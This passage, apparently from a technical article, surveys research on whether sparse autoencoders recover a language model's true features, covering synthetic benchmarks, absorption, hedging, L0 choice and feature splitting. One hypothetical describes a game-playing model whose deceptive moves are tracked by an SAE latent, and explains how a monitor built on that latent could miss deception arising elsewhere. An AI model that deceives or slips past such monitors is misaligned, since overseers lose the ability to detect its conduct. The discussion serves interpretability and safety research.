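One of their examples uses an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines to look for concepts that predict how many readers a headline attracts. They treat the concepts it finds as hypotheses for further study. The latents can be useful for this without matching anything in the network that produced the representations. For example, a latent for "protests or actions of dissent" could help explain what readers click on even if the network had no such variable. Success here is therefore good evidence that SAEs find patterns in text, but much weaker evidence that they show how a model works.

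Peng and colleagues also count the attribution graphs as discoveries. That claim is about the model, so the candidates need further tests. For example, the dictionary supplied two "green" latents that looked the same, but their connections to later latents suggested that one was really about hex codes. Anthropic's researchers then wrote a new prompt that could have shown this label to be wrong, and the label still fit. One prompt is a weak test, but the researchers would not have thought to try it just from reading the texts that activate the latent.

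## What the training objective finds when the true features are known

Anthropic's researchers could test the label "hex codes" with one more prompt, but they had no list of Claude's features to compare the whole dictionary with. Researchers can know the true features if they make up the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each one occurs, and add up the directions that occur together to make each activation. They then train an SAE on these activations and count how many of the chosen directions its dictionary contains. Microscopists calibrate in a similar way with a lettered grid, as the Event Horizon Telescope's astronomers did with an invented disc.

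Synthetic data with known features favour the SAE, because every activation is a sum of a few directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call these tests a lower bound, since a design that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the hypothesis may not hold in a real model.

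### Conditions for recovery

Mathematicians worked on whether recovery is possible well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Suppose that each activation has M numbers, that there are N features, and that at most K of them are present at once. If someone already knows the N directions, the theory of compressed sensing says that they can work out each feature's strength from the activation, with high probability, when

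M > C · K log(N/K)

where C is a constant. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply this condition to neural networks. N appears only inside the logarithm, so adding features to the list costs little, but having more of them present on the same input costs a lot. With C set to 1 and natural logarithms, 3,200 features with 20 present need just over 101 dimensions. Doubling the number of features raises this to about 115, while doubling the number present raises it to about 175.

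An SAE has a harder task because it must find the directions as well as the strengths. Klindt and colleagues, citing Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), report that sparse coding should recover the true features except for their order and scale. Such results require that few features are present at a time, that the directions are distinct enough that two different short lists of features never add up to the same activation, and that the features occur in many different combinations in the data. The two-neuron example from the first section breaks these conditions because two features at a time are not few in a two-dimensional space.

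These guarantees also concern the best possible solution, which may be very hard to find. Even with the dictionary fixed, nobody knows an efficient method that finds the sparsest description in every case. An SAE's one-step encoder doesn't search for it, and Klindt and colleagues report a proof that an encoder this simple cannot achieve the best recovery the theory allows. An SAE can therefore fail to recover a dictionary that is recoverable in principle.

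### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far SAEs fall short. They drew 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each activation was a weighted sum of, on average, 20 of these features, with weights that varied moderately around 1. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the true number of features and the average number present. The designs were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the last of which is also trained to reconstruct each activation using only the first part of its dictionary.

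In the first version of the experiment, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose direction came within a cosine of 0.8. (By luck alone, the nearest of 3,200 random directions in this space would typically have a cosine of about 0.35.)

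In the second version, some features were about 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers find in language models. The SAEs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found a few more features of medium frequency, but missed some of the most common.

All of these dictionaries would have looked reasonably good to someone who saw only the explained variance. TopK's results also differ between the two versions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its rigid rule makes training less likely to settle on a wrong answer. They also gave it the right number of features, which was a further advantage. They do not recommend TopK on the strength of this result. On a real model, it did little better than versions of itself with frozen random parts, and they call its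 success on the synthetic data an artefact of the simple set-up.

The test data were also unusually difficult. The formula above, with C set to 1, puts them at the edge of what is possible, although the true constant is unknown. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because real SAEs have about that many latents per dimension, but the same ratio produces much more overlap in a small space than in a large one. In their data, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.37. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it is 0.15, and they estimate that the small language model Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to be that crowded.

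Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test on this roomier benchmark, in which 34 features are present on average. They ran each design with an L0 of 20 and with an L0 of 100. The match in the table is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its most similar latent.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Match, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Match, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
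| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

So crowding can't be the whole explanation. BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained 89% of the variance, but its latents were on average closer to perpendicular to the true features than parallel to them.

### Why common features win

The bias towards common features follows from the first term of the loss. Suppose for simplicity that the features are at right angles to each other, and that a dictionary leaves out feature i. Its absence adds

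pᵢ · E[cᵢ²]

to the average squared error, where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the feature and cᵢ is its strength when present. A feature of strength 1 that occurs in 1% of inputs adds 0.01. One of strength 3 adds 0.018 even if it occurs in only 0.2% of them, because strength counts by its square. Whether the network relies on the feature doesn't enter into the calculation.

The same formula shows that rare features matter little to the score. In the second version of the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten. The most common share q of the features then accounts for about 1 − 10^(−4.3q) of all occurrences. This is 55% for the most common 8% of features and nearly 99% for the most common 43%, the share that TopK recovered. An SAE could miss the other 57% of the features and lose little more than 1%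 of what it has to reconstruct. This objective is therefore weakest for researchers who are looking for something that a model seldom represents.

Frequency can't explain the failures in the first version, where all the features were equally common and three designs still missed almost all of them. The likely reason is that many wrong dictionaries reconstruct activations well. The best match among 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given activation, so it alone can account for 0.35², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 latents in turn removed a tenth of what was left, together they would remove 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An SAE's encoder picks all its latents at once and does less well than this, but the calculation shows that 67% doesn't prove that the SAE found the right directions.

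A better encoder may even make the problem worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the previous latents left unexplained. These SAEs reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features, because their extra flexibility let them fit the interference between overlapping directions. This result complicates Klindt and colleagues' explanation that SAEs fall short because their encoder is too simple.

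### Absorption

The second term of the loss, the sparsity penalty, causes a separate problem when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" is always a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows that an SAE can reduce this penalty by using the latent for the specific feature to represent the general one too, so that the general latent doesn't have to activate.

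Let the parent feature "starts with S" have direction f₁ and the child feature "short" have direction f₂, both of length one and at right angles. The word "short" produces the activation f₁ + f₂. A dictionary that keeps the two features separate needs two latents at value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a merged latent in the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 needs only that latent, at value √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. If the SAE's designer doesn't fix the length of the directions, the merged latent can have the direction f₁ + f₂ and the value 1, which lowers the penalty to λ, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues.

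The parent keeps its own latent for all other words beginning with S, but training must keep that latent inactive on "short". The encoder can do this by using f₁ − f₂ instead of f₁, which gives 1 when the parent occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when the child is also present. Suppose the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The average penalty with separate latents, in units of λ, is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. Merging reduces it to 0.27 with directions of length one, or 0.25 without that restriction.

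Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features with these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present, as the calculation predicts. The other two features were unaffected. The effect was weaker when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent's latent dropping from 1 to 0.67 when both were present.

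They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and classified such words fairly well, but it was inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with a linear probe's "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but the latent for "short" was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Setting this latent to zero badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had little effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it.

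This is good evidence that the network represented "starts with S" on the word "short" even though the latent with that label did not activate. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds published by others, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. It also affects designs without an L1 penalty, since under TopK a merged latent frees a place for another latent. Absorption may explain some of the latents that Tian and colleagues found inactive on half the texts that should have activated them.

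### Hedging

A larger dictionary makes absorption worse, but a smaller one has a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the squared error. When a dictionary has too few latents to give every feature its own, and the features are correlated, training mixes them. It would be better for the dictionary to represent some features cleanly and ignore the rest.

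The smallest case has a single latent and the same f₁ and f₂ as before. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of activations are f₁ alone, 10% are f₁ + f₂ and the rest are zero. Let the latent have the direction l = l₁f₁ + l₂f₂, of length one, and let its value be the inner product of l with the activation. The average squared error is then

0.3 (1 − l₁²) + 0.1 (2 − (l₁ + l₂)²)

A latent that points exactly along f₁ has l₁ = 1 and l₂ = 0. It reconstructs f₁ perfectly but misses f₂ whenever f₂ occurs, which gives an error of 0.10. The error is smallest at about l₁ = 0.96 and l₂ = 0.29, where it is 0.07. This latent is a mixture that reconstructs f₁ imperfectly but reconstructs the pair better than the pure latent does. Raising the sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the mixture is active no more often than the pure latent.

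If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a *negative* amount of the other. If the features are only weakly correlated, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent this mixing, and so can a dictionary large enough for both.

In real models, Chanin and colleagues had to look for traces of mixing instead. They took a trained SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should change along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the change expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, they found hedging at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger dictionaries. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was for "rel", an attribute that web pages use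 mainly for such links.

Chanin and colleagues expect some hedging in nearly all latents, because dictionaries for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and few features are wholly unrelated. A latent that mixes in a little of other features can still have an accurate label, but steering with it also raises those features, as steering with a pair did in the last section.

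### The wrong number of active latents

Limiting how many latents can be active has much the same effect as limiting how many there are. Researchers usually treat L0, the number of latents active on an input, as a matter of preference, trading sparsity against accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that setting it wrong corrupts the dictionary.

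One experiment used synthetic data built from 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition. On average, 11 features were present at a time, with random correlations between them. An SAE with a matching L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures of features, though many remained correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

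The researchers also built an SAE by hand, using the true features as its directions, and limited it to the same 5 active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The hand-built SAE had to leave out about half of the features present, while the trained one could partly reconstruct the features it would otherwise have left out by mixing a little of each into the latents of features that usually occur with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts from that dictionary will move away from it. They observed this in a smaller experiment with five features, where L0 was 1.8 and the correct value was 2.

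This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each level of sparsity. In this experiment, a researcher using that method would reject the true dictionary for a wrong one at any L0 below 11.

In a real model, nobody knows the correct L0. The researchers propose using the overlap between latents' directions as a clue, because latents that mix features have some of those features in common and so overlap more. In the synthetic data, the average overlap between pairs of latents was smallest at the true L0. In one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Meta's small open model Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected known concepts best when L0 was around 200. Because many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too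 sparse.

The synthetic result is convincing, but the figure of 200 is less certain. On one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, so it can rule out very low values but can't identify the best one. The absorption study, which also used Gemma 2 2B, found the cleanest latents for first letters at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though its researchers warn against treating these ranges as optimal. Perhaps no single value is right. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer and others more mixed, which would be expected if the limit was too loose for some features and still too tight for others.

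### Repairs

All these faults come from particular terms or limits in the training objective, so a natural response is to change it. Several changes work, each addressing a particular fault.

TopK, which avoids the L1 penalty's shrinking of latent values, did best in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but its results depend on k, which the designer chooses. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50. In the same experiment, Group Bias Adaptation, which trains groups of latents to be active at set frequencies, recovered all the features when those frequencies covered the true range and 3.9% when they did not.

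Matryoshka SAEs are a remedy for absorption. Training sums the losses of several nested dictionaries, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A general latent such as "starts with S" tends to end up in the smallest dictionary, which has no latent for "short", so failing to fire on "short" would increase the error. However, the smallest dictionary is a very small SAE, and small SAEs hedge. Chanin and colleagues therefore describe the design as trading absorption for hedging.

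Absorption and hedging push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, since absorption subtracts some of the child and hedging adds some. Weighting the loss of the inner dictionary at 0.25 made the two nearly cancel on a synthetic example with one parent and three children. On Gemma 2 2B, a similar adjustment improved several scores over both the ordinary and the Matryoshka designs. A single weight can't balance every family of features, though, and both faults remained.

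It is hard to say which design is best overall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on their own benchmark that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents of the five designs they trained, despite reconstructing poorly. Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark with their own settings and found Matryoshka the worst of four. The two teams measured the match with the true features differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK. Both teams agree that explained variance is a poor guide and that no design they ran on the benchmark recovered the features perfectly.

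There is some reason to think that the benchmark resembles real models, as a calibration specimen should. Its features form hierarchies and tend to occur together, and it reproduces several earlier findings about SAEs trained on language models. For example, in both settings Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents but reconstruct badly, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on those tests.

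Another repair penalises latents for pointing in similar directions. *Sanity Checks* shares several authors with an earlier proposal of this kind. The penalty suits the "short" example, where the merged direction has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent, while the two true features have a cosine of zero. But it helps only to the extent that the network's own features are nearly at right angles. If a model represents two related concepts with similar directions, the penalty will push their latents apart.

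The same difficulty affects the other repairs. TopK assumes that every input contains the same number of features, and Matryoshka assumes that general features should come first. Each assumption helps training find the right dictionary if it is true of the network. Researchers can check whether it is true on synthetic data, because they chose whether to build it into the data. To check it on a language model, they would already need to know how the model's features are organised.

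### Compression and the model's own task

Even an objective that passed every synthetic test might not find the units a language model uses. An SAE learns to compress activations into short lists, while the language model learned to predict text, and nothing guarantees that the best units for one task are the best for the other. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* points out that this difference doesn't show up in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues. Those networks only had to store features and return them, so an SAE that compresses their activations is solving nearly the same problem.

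The post illustrates the worry with two hypothetical cases. In one, developers remove Wikipedia from a large collection of text and train a language model on the rest. A researcher then trains an SAE on the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because that helps compress the activations. But the model was not trained on Wikipedia, so there was no reason for it to reserve a direction for that style. The latent would describe a pattern in the researcher's text that shows up in the activations.

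In the other case, a model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and an SAE trained on its activations has a latent that fits "strategic deception". Suppose the model has no such variable, and its deceptions come from a broader variable for power dynamics. In these games the deceptive moves happen to cluster in one direction, so the latent passes every test on similar games. Someone who uses the latent to monitor the model in a different setting could miss deception that comes from the same broader variable.

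A defender of SAEs can answer that a network trained on rich data will tend to learn the variables that generated the data, so the features of the data and those of the model largely coincide. Klindt and colleagues describe a supporting theorem. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network that has learned to classify them perfectly must represent the underlying variables linearly. But the theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are variables, which excludes superposition, the reason for using an SAE. It also applies to classifiers at the optimum of their training, whereas a language model is not a classifier and has not reached its optimum.

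The worry applies to the claim that SAE latents are the units in which the model computes. As the post acknowledges, it doesn't apply to using SAEs as a convenient way to describe and edit activations. The post proposes a test of the claim that doesn't use the dataset. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, anyone can read the feature directions off the weights. In the proposed test, a researcher would therefore try to tell five latents from a real SAE apart from five invented directions with similar properties, using the model's weights and at most one prompt. If the latents are the model's own features, the weights should act on them differently from the invented directions. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, because a network that computes with overlapping features benefits from suppressing small amounts of interference, and it can do so only along the directions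 it uses.

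## Whether features split or persist as the dictionary grows

Researchers choose the number of latents in an SAE's dictionary before they train it. A larger dictionary sometimes replaces one latent with several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. The original latent may have been a coarse view of three things that the network distinguishes, which the larger SAE showed in more detail, as a microscope does at higher magnification. Or the network may use a single variable, which the larger SAE split into three because it had more latents available.

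Two studies have tracked latents across dictionaries of increasing size. One concludes that no dictionary size gives the right units, while the other concludes that larger dictionaries recover more and more of the same units.

### Copying latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for "canonical" units, meaning a unique, complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also compared two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

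The first method, SAE stitching, works because a reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent. A researcher can copy a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which adds its term to the sum, and check whether the squared error falls. Suppose an activation is 3f₁ + 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the smaller dictionary contains only f₁. Its error is 2² = 4. Copying in a latent for f₂ removes the error, but copying in a second latent for f₁ instead raises it from 4 to 3² + 2² = 13, because the reconstruction then counts f₁ twice.

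The researchers couldn't test every combination of latents, so they sorted the larger dictionary's latents by direction. They called a latent novel if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (0.4 for Gemma), and a reconstruction latent if it was above that threshold for any of them. Adding novel latents to the smaller dictionary usually reduced the error. Adding reconstruction latents usually increased it, so they used these to replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

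In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size, and adding them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. For one of them, which responds to "make sure", the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also did particularly badly on text where that latent was active. It had therefore missed some information altogether.

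The reconstruction latents are a greater problem for the idea of canonical units than the small dictionary's incompleteness, which is to be expected. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger SAE had merged them. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even if colour and shape are independent, whereas absorption requires one feature to imply another.

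### Breaking latents into meta-latents

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Its 2,304 meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the directions of 49,152 ordinary latents, using an average of four meta-latents for each. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

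The researchers then gave a language model the labels of the meta-latents used to reconstruct one latent and asked it to pick that latent's own label out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong labels came from random latents, so the label "scientists" alone would often be enough to pick out Einstein. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists.

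Even a perfect decomposition would not show that the network builds a feature from the parts we find. A network could have its own variable for Einstein and give it a direction close to the one for "scientist" because both make similar words more likely. The Einstein direction would then be partly a sum of others, though the network never assembled it from them. The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which the researchers could substitute for them with little loss. So a small dictionary's directions can be combined to approximate a large dictionary's directions well, but this does not show whether the network uses either set.

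Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They note that they studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that such units exist and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then find. They postulate that every activation x is a sum

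x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

in which the directions a₁ to a_M are the network's "atoms", no strength z is negative, and at most K strengths are above zero for any input. As in the recovery results of the last section, the atoms must also be distinct enough that two different lists of K atoms never produce the same activation.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which the atoms are unique. It assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, and that their strengths vary freely rather than keeping to a few fixed proportions. Suppose another dictionary, whose directions are also distinct enough, describes every activation exactly. Some inputs will then need at least K of its directions. If it is the same size as the original and no input needs more than K, it contains the same atoms, possibly in a different order. If it is smaller, some input will need at least 2K.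 The researchers have published machine-checkable versions of their proofs, so only the assumptions are open to dispute.

The coloured shapes don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so they aren't a counterexample, even though "blue square" describes with one direction what the atoms describe with two. No single shape is both red and blue, and the colours and shapes have fixed strengths. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, one direction could no longer describe every blue square exactly.

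A single latent could still come close to an exact description. Suppose the two atoms are at right angles and their strengths are independent, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average squared length of the activation is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. A latent pointing halfway between the atoms leaves an average squared error of 1/12, so it captures seven-eighths of that average squared length. An SAE trained with a strong sparsity penalty might well use this one latent instead of two, because the lower penalty could outweigh the added error. A theorem that covers only exact descriptions can't rule this out.

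The second theorem, which the researchers call the recovery principle, allows for error. It applies to a dictionary that may use K latents per input, the correct number, and whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that each input contains exactly K atoms, that their strengths spread over a continuous range, and that any atom sometimes occurs without any other. Under these conditions, a dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

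pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C doesn't depend on dictionary size. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add less common ones.

The theorem guarantees recovery of only a small part of the dictionary. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows as the square root of m, so making the dictionary 32 times as large increases that number less than sixfold. Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations and suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

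A third theorem covers parents and children, such as "starts with S" and "short". It says that a large enough dictionary has a latent that is active whenever the parent is present and another for each child. This seems to contradict the finding that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. An identity in the paper explains the difference. If the parent has strength z₁ and direction a₁, and the child has z₂ and a₂, then for any number λ

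z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂) a₁ + z₂ (a₂ − λa₁)

Absorption is the case λ = −1. The child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent is left with z₁ − z₂, which is zero if the two are equally strong. The theorem assumes that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, so z₁ − z₂ would sometimes be negative, but an SAE's latents can't be. The theorem therefore excludes absorption through an assumption about strengths that may not hold in a given network.

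### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so a search engine, for example, can compare texts by comparing their vectors. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors of about 90 million texts.

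They first predicted that many latents in a small dictionary would have a match in every larger one. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through all five larger sizes. The table gives this share for three sizes. Its last two columns show the results of retraining the smaller SAE with 128 active latents per text instead of the original 32 or 64.

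| Latents in the smaller dictionary | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space of 3,072 dimensions. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But fewer than half of the latents from the dictionaries with 32,768 latents persisted, even though they needed a match in only two larger dictionaries. The theory doesn't predict a particular percentage, so it is hard to say whether 70% or 39% counts in its favour.

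The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Usually about 1% of these directions matched across collections, and at most 15% did. PCA is a weak baseline because its directions can shift a great deal when the mix of texts changes. The result still shows that the dictionaries don't depend entirely on their training texts. But any two large collections share many topics and phrases, so the shared latents could reflect that overlap as well as how the network represents the texts.

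The researchers also compared the two networks and found about 11,000 pairs of latents in the largest dictionaries that were active on much the same texts, with a correlation of at least 0.7. They suggest that different networks may be built from the same atoms, but the result would be the same if both networks preserved a pattern in the texts.

### Parents that disappear and return

The third prediction was about broad (parent) categories and the narrower (child) categories within them. For categories such as a word's first letter, a city's country or an animal's family, Peng and colleagues found the single latent that best detected the category, then tested it on separate examples. On average, these latents detected both broad and narrow categories best in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some broad categories changed oddly as the dictionary grew. The table shows how many words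 beginning with certain pairs of letters activated the best latent for "starts with A" in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Latents | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the latent for the parent feature, "starts with A", missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", which had their own latents. In the dictionary with 131,072, it covered nearly all of these words again, while the separate latents remained. Someone who stopped at 2,048 latents could easily have concluded that "starts with A" was never a single feature.

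The researchers explain this with an example in which the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". A text about a cat contains "pet" and "cat", and one about a dog contains "pet" and "dog". If an SAE has only one latent for these atoms, the best direction is two parts "pet" to one part each of "cat" and "dog", and it is active for both animals. With two latents, the SAE learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", which reconstruct both kinds of text perfectly, but no latent is active for pets in general. With three, it can learn the atoms. The researchers call the mixtures "molecules".

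But the third latent is useful only if the SAE is also allowed more active latents, since the atoms need two per text and the molecules need one. In the main experiment, the number of active latents rose from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the largest, so size and sparsity changed together. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They acknowledge that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 produces mixtures. The return of "starts with A" is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

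Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent may itself be a molecule. Templeton and colleagues found latents close to it for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that these directions are similar because each includes an atom for the area, and that the SAE didn't separate the parts because its sparsity penalty was too high.

It is also uncertain how well large dictionaries represent hierarchies. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary, such as "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". A pair counted only if the parent was active on at least about 70% of the texts that activated the child. This criterion leaves out the pairs that absorption has damaged most, so the total doesn't show how common the damage is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues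 (2026) found that absorption systematically made the hierarchies worse in SAEs trained on visual data. They also found a soft form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child becomes stronger. A test of whether the parent is active above a threshold can miss this.

### How far the two studies disagree

Leask and colleagues ask how many of the larger dictionary's latents are new, while Peng and colleagues ask how many of the smaller dictionary's latents survive. Both numbers can be high. If all 4,096 latents of a small dictionary survived in one with 131,072, 97% of the larger dictionary would still be new. Splitting and survival can also occur together. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 879 resembled something in the dictionary of 768, so at least one of the 768 must have resembled more than one latent in the larger dictionary.

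The threshold of 0.7 used in both studies is also lenient. In the last section's example of absorption, the merged direction for "short" had a cosine of 0.71 with "starts with S", so it would count as a match for the parent although it is active on only one word. Peng and colleagues guard against this by also comparing when latents are active. By that measure, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents persisted from the dictionaries of 4,096, somewhat fewer than when matched by direction.

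The settings also differ. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the total number of latents grew more than a hundredfold. According to the atomic theory, that is too few active latents for these SAEs to separate their molecules, so the theory would predict the Einstein latent's decomposition. Defenders of canonical units can therefore accept the experimental result without accepting the conclusion. To support their view, they would need to train large GPT-2 dictionaries with more active latents and show that the latents no longer break down, which neither study did.

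The two studies also treat different dictionaries as basic. Leask and colleagues break the latents of a large dictionary into parts that resemble a smaller one's. Peng and colleagues instead break up a Gemini latent from the smaller dictionary, which has 4,096 latents. This latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They write its direction as a sum of 17 directions from the dictionary of 131,072, the largest of which separate these meanings. They call the larger dictionary's latents proxies for atoms, since there is no guarantee that these latents are the real atoms. If one direction is the sum of two others, we can't tell from the algebra which of the three the network uses.

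Finally, an embedding model's vector is its final output, trained to make texts easy to compare, and no later layer reads it. The GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. The residual stream has to carry intermediate results as well as a description of the text. Peng and colleagues name it as a natural next place to test their theory. Until someone tests it there, the theory's success on embeddings is weak evidence about whether Claude's activations are made of atoms.

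### Networks without a complete list of features

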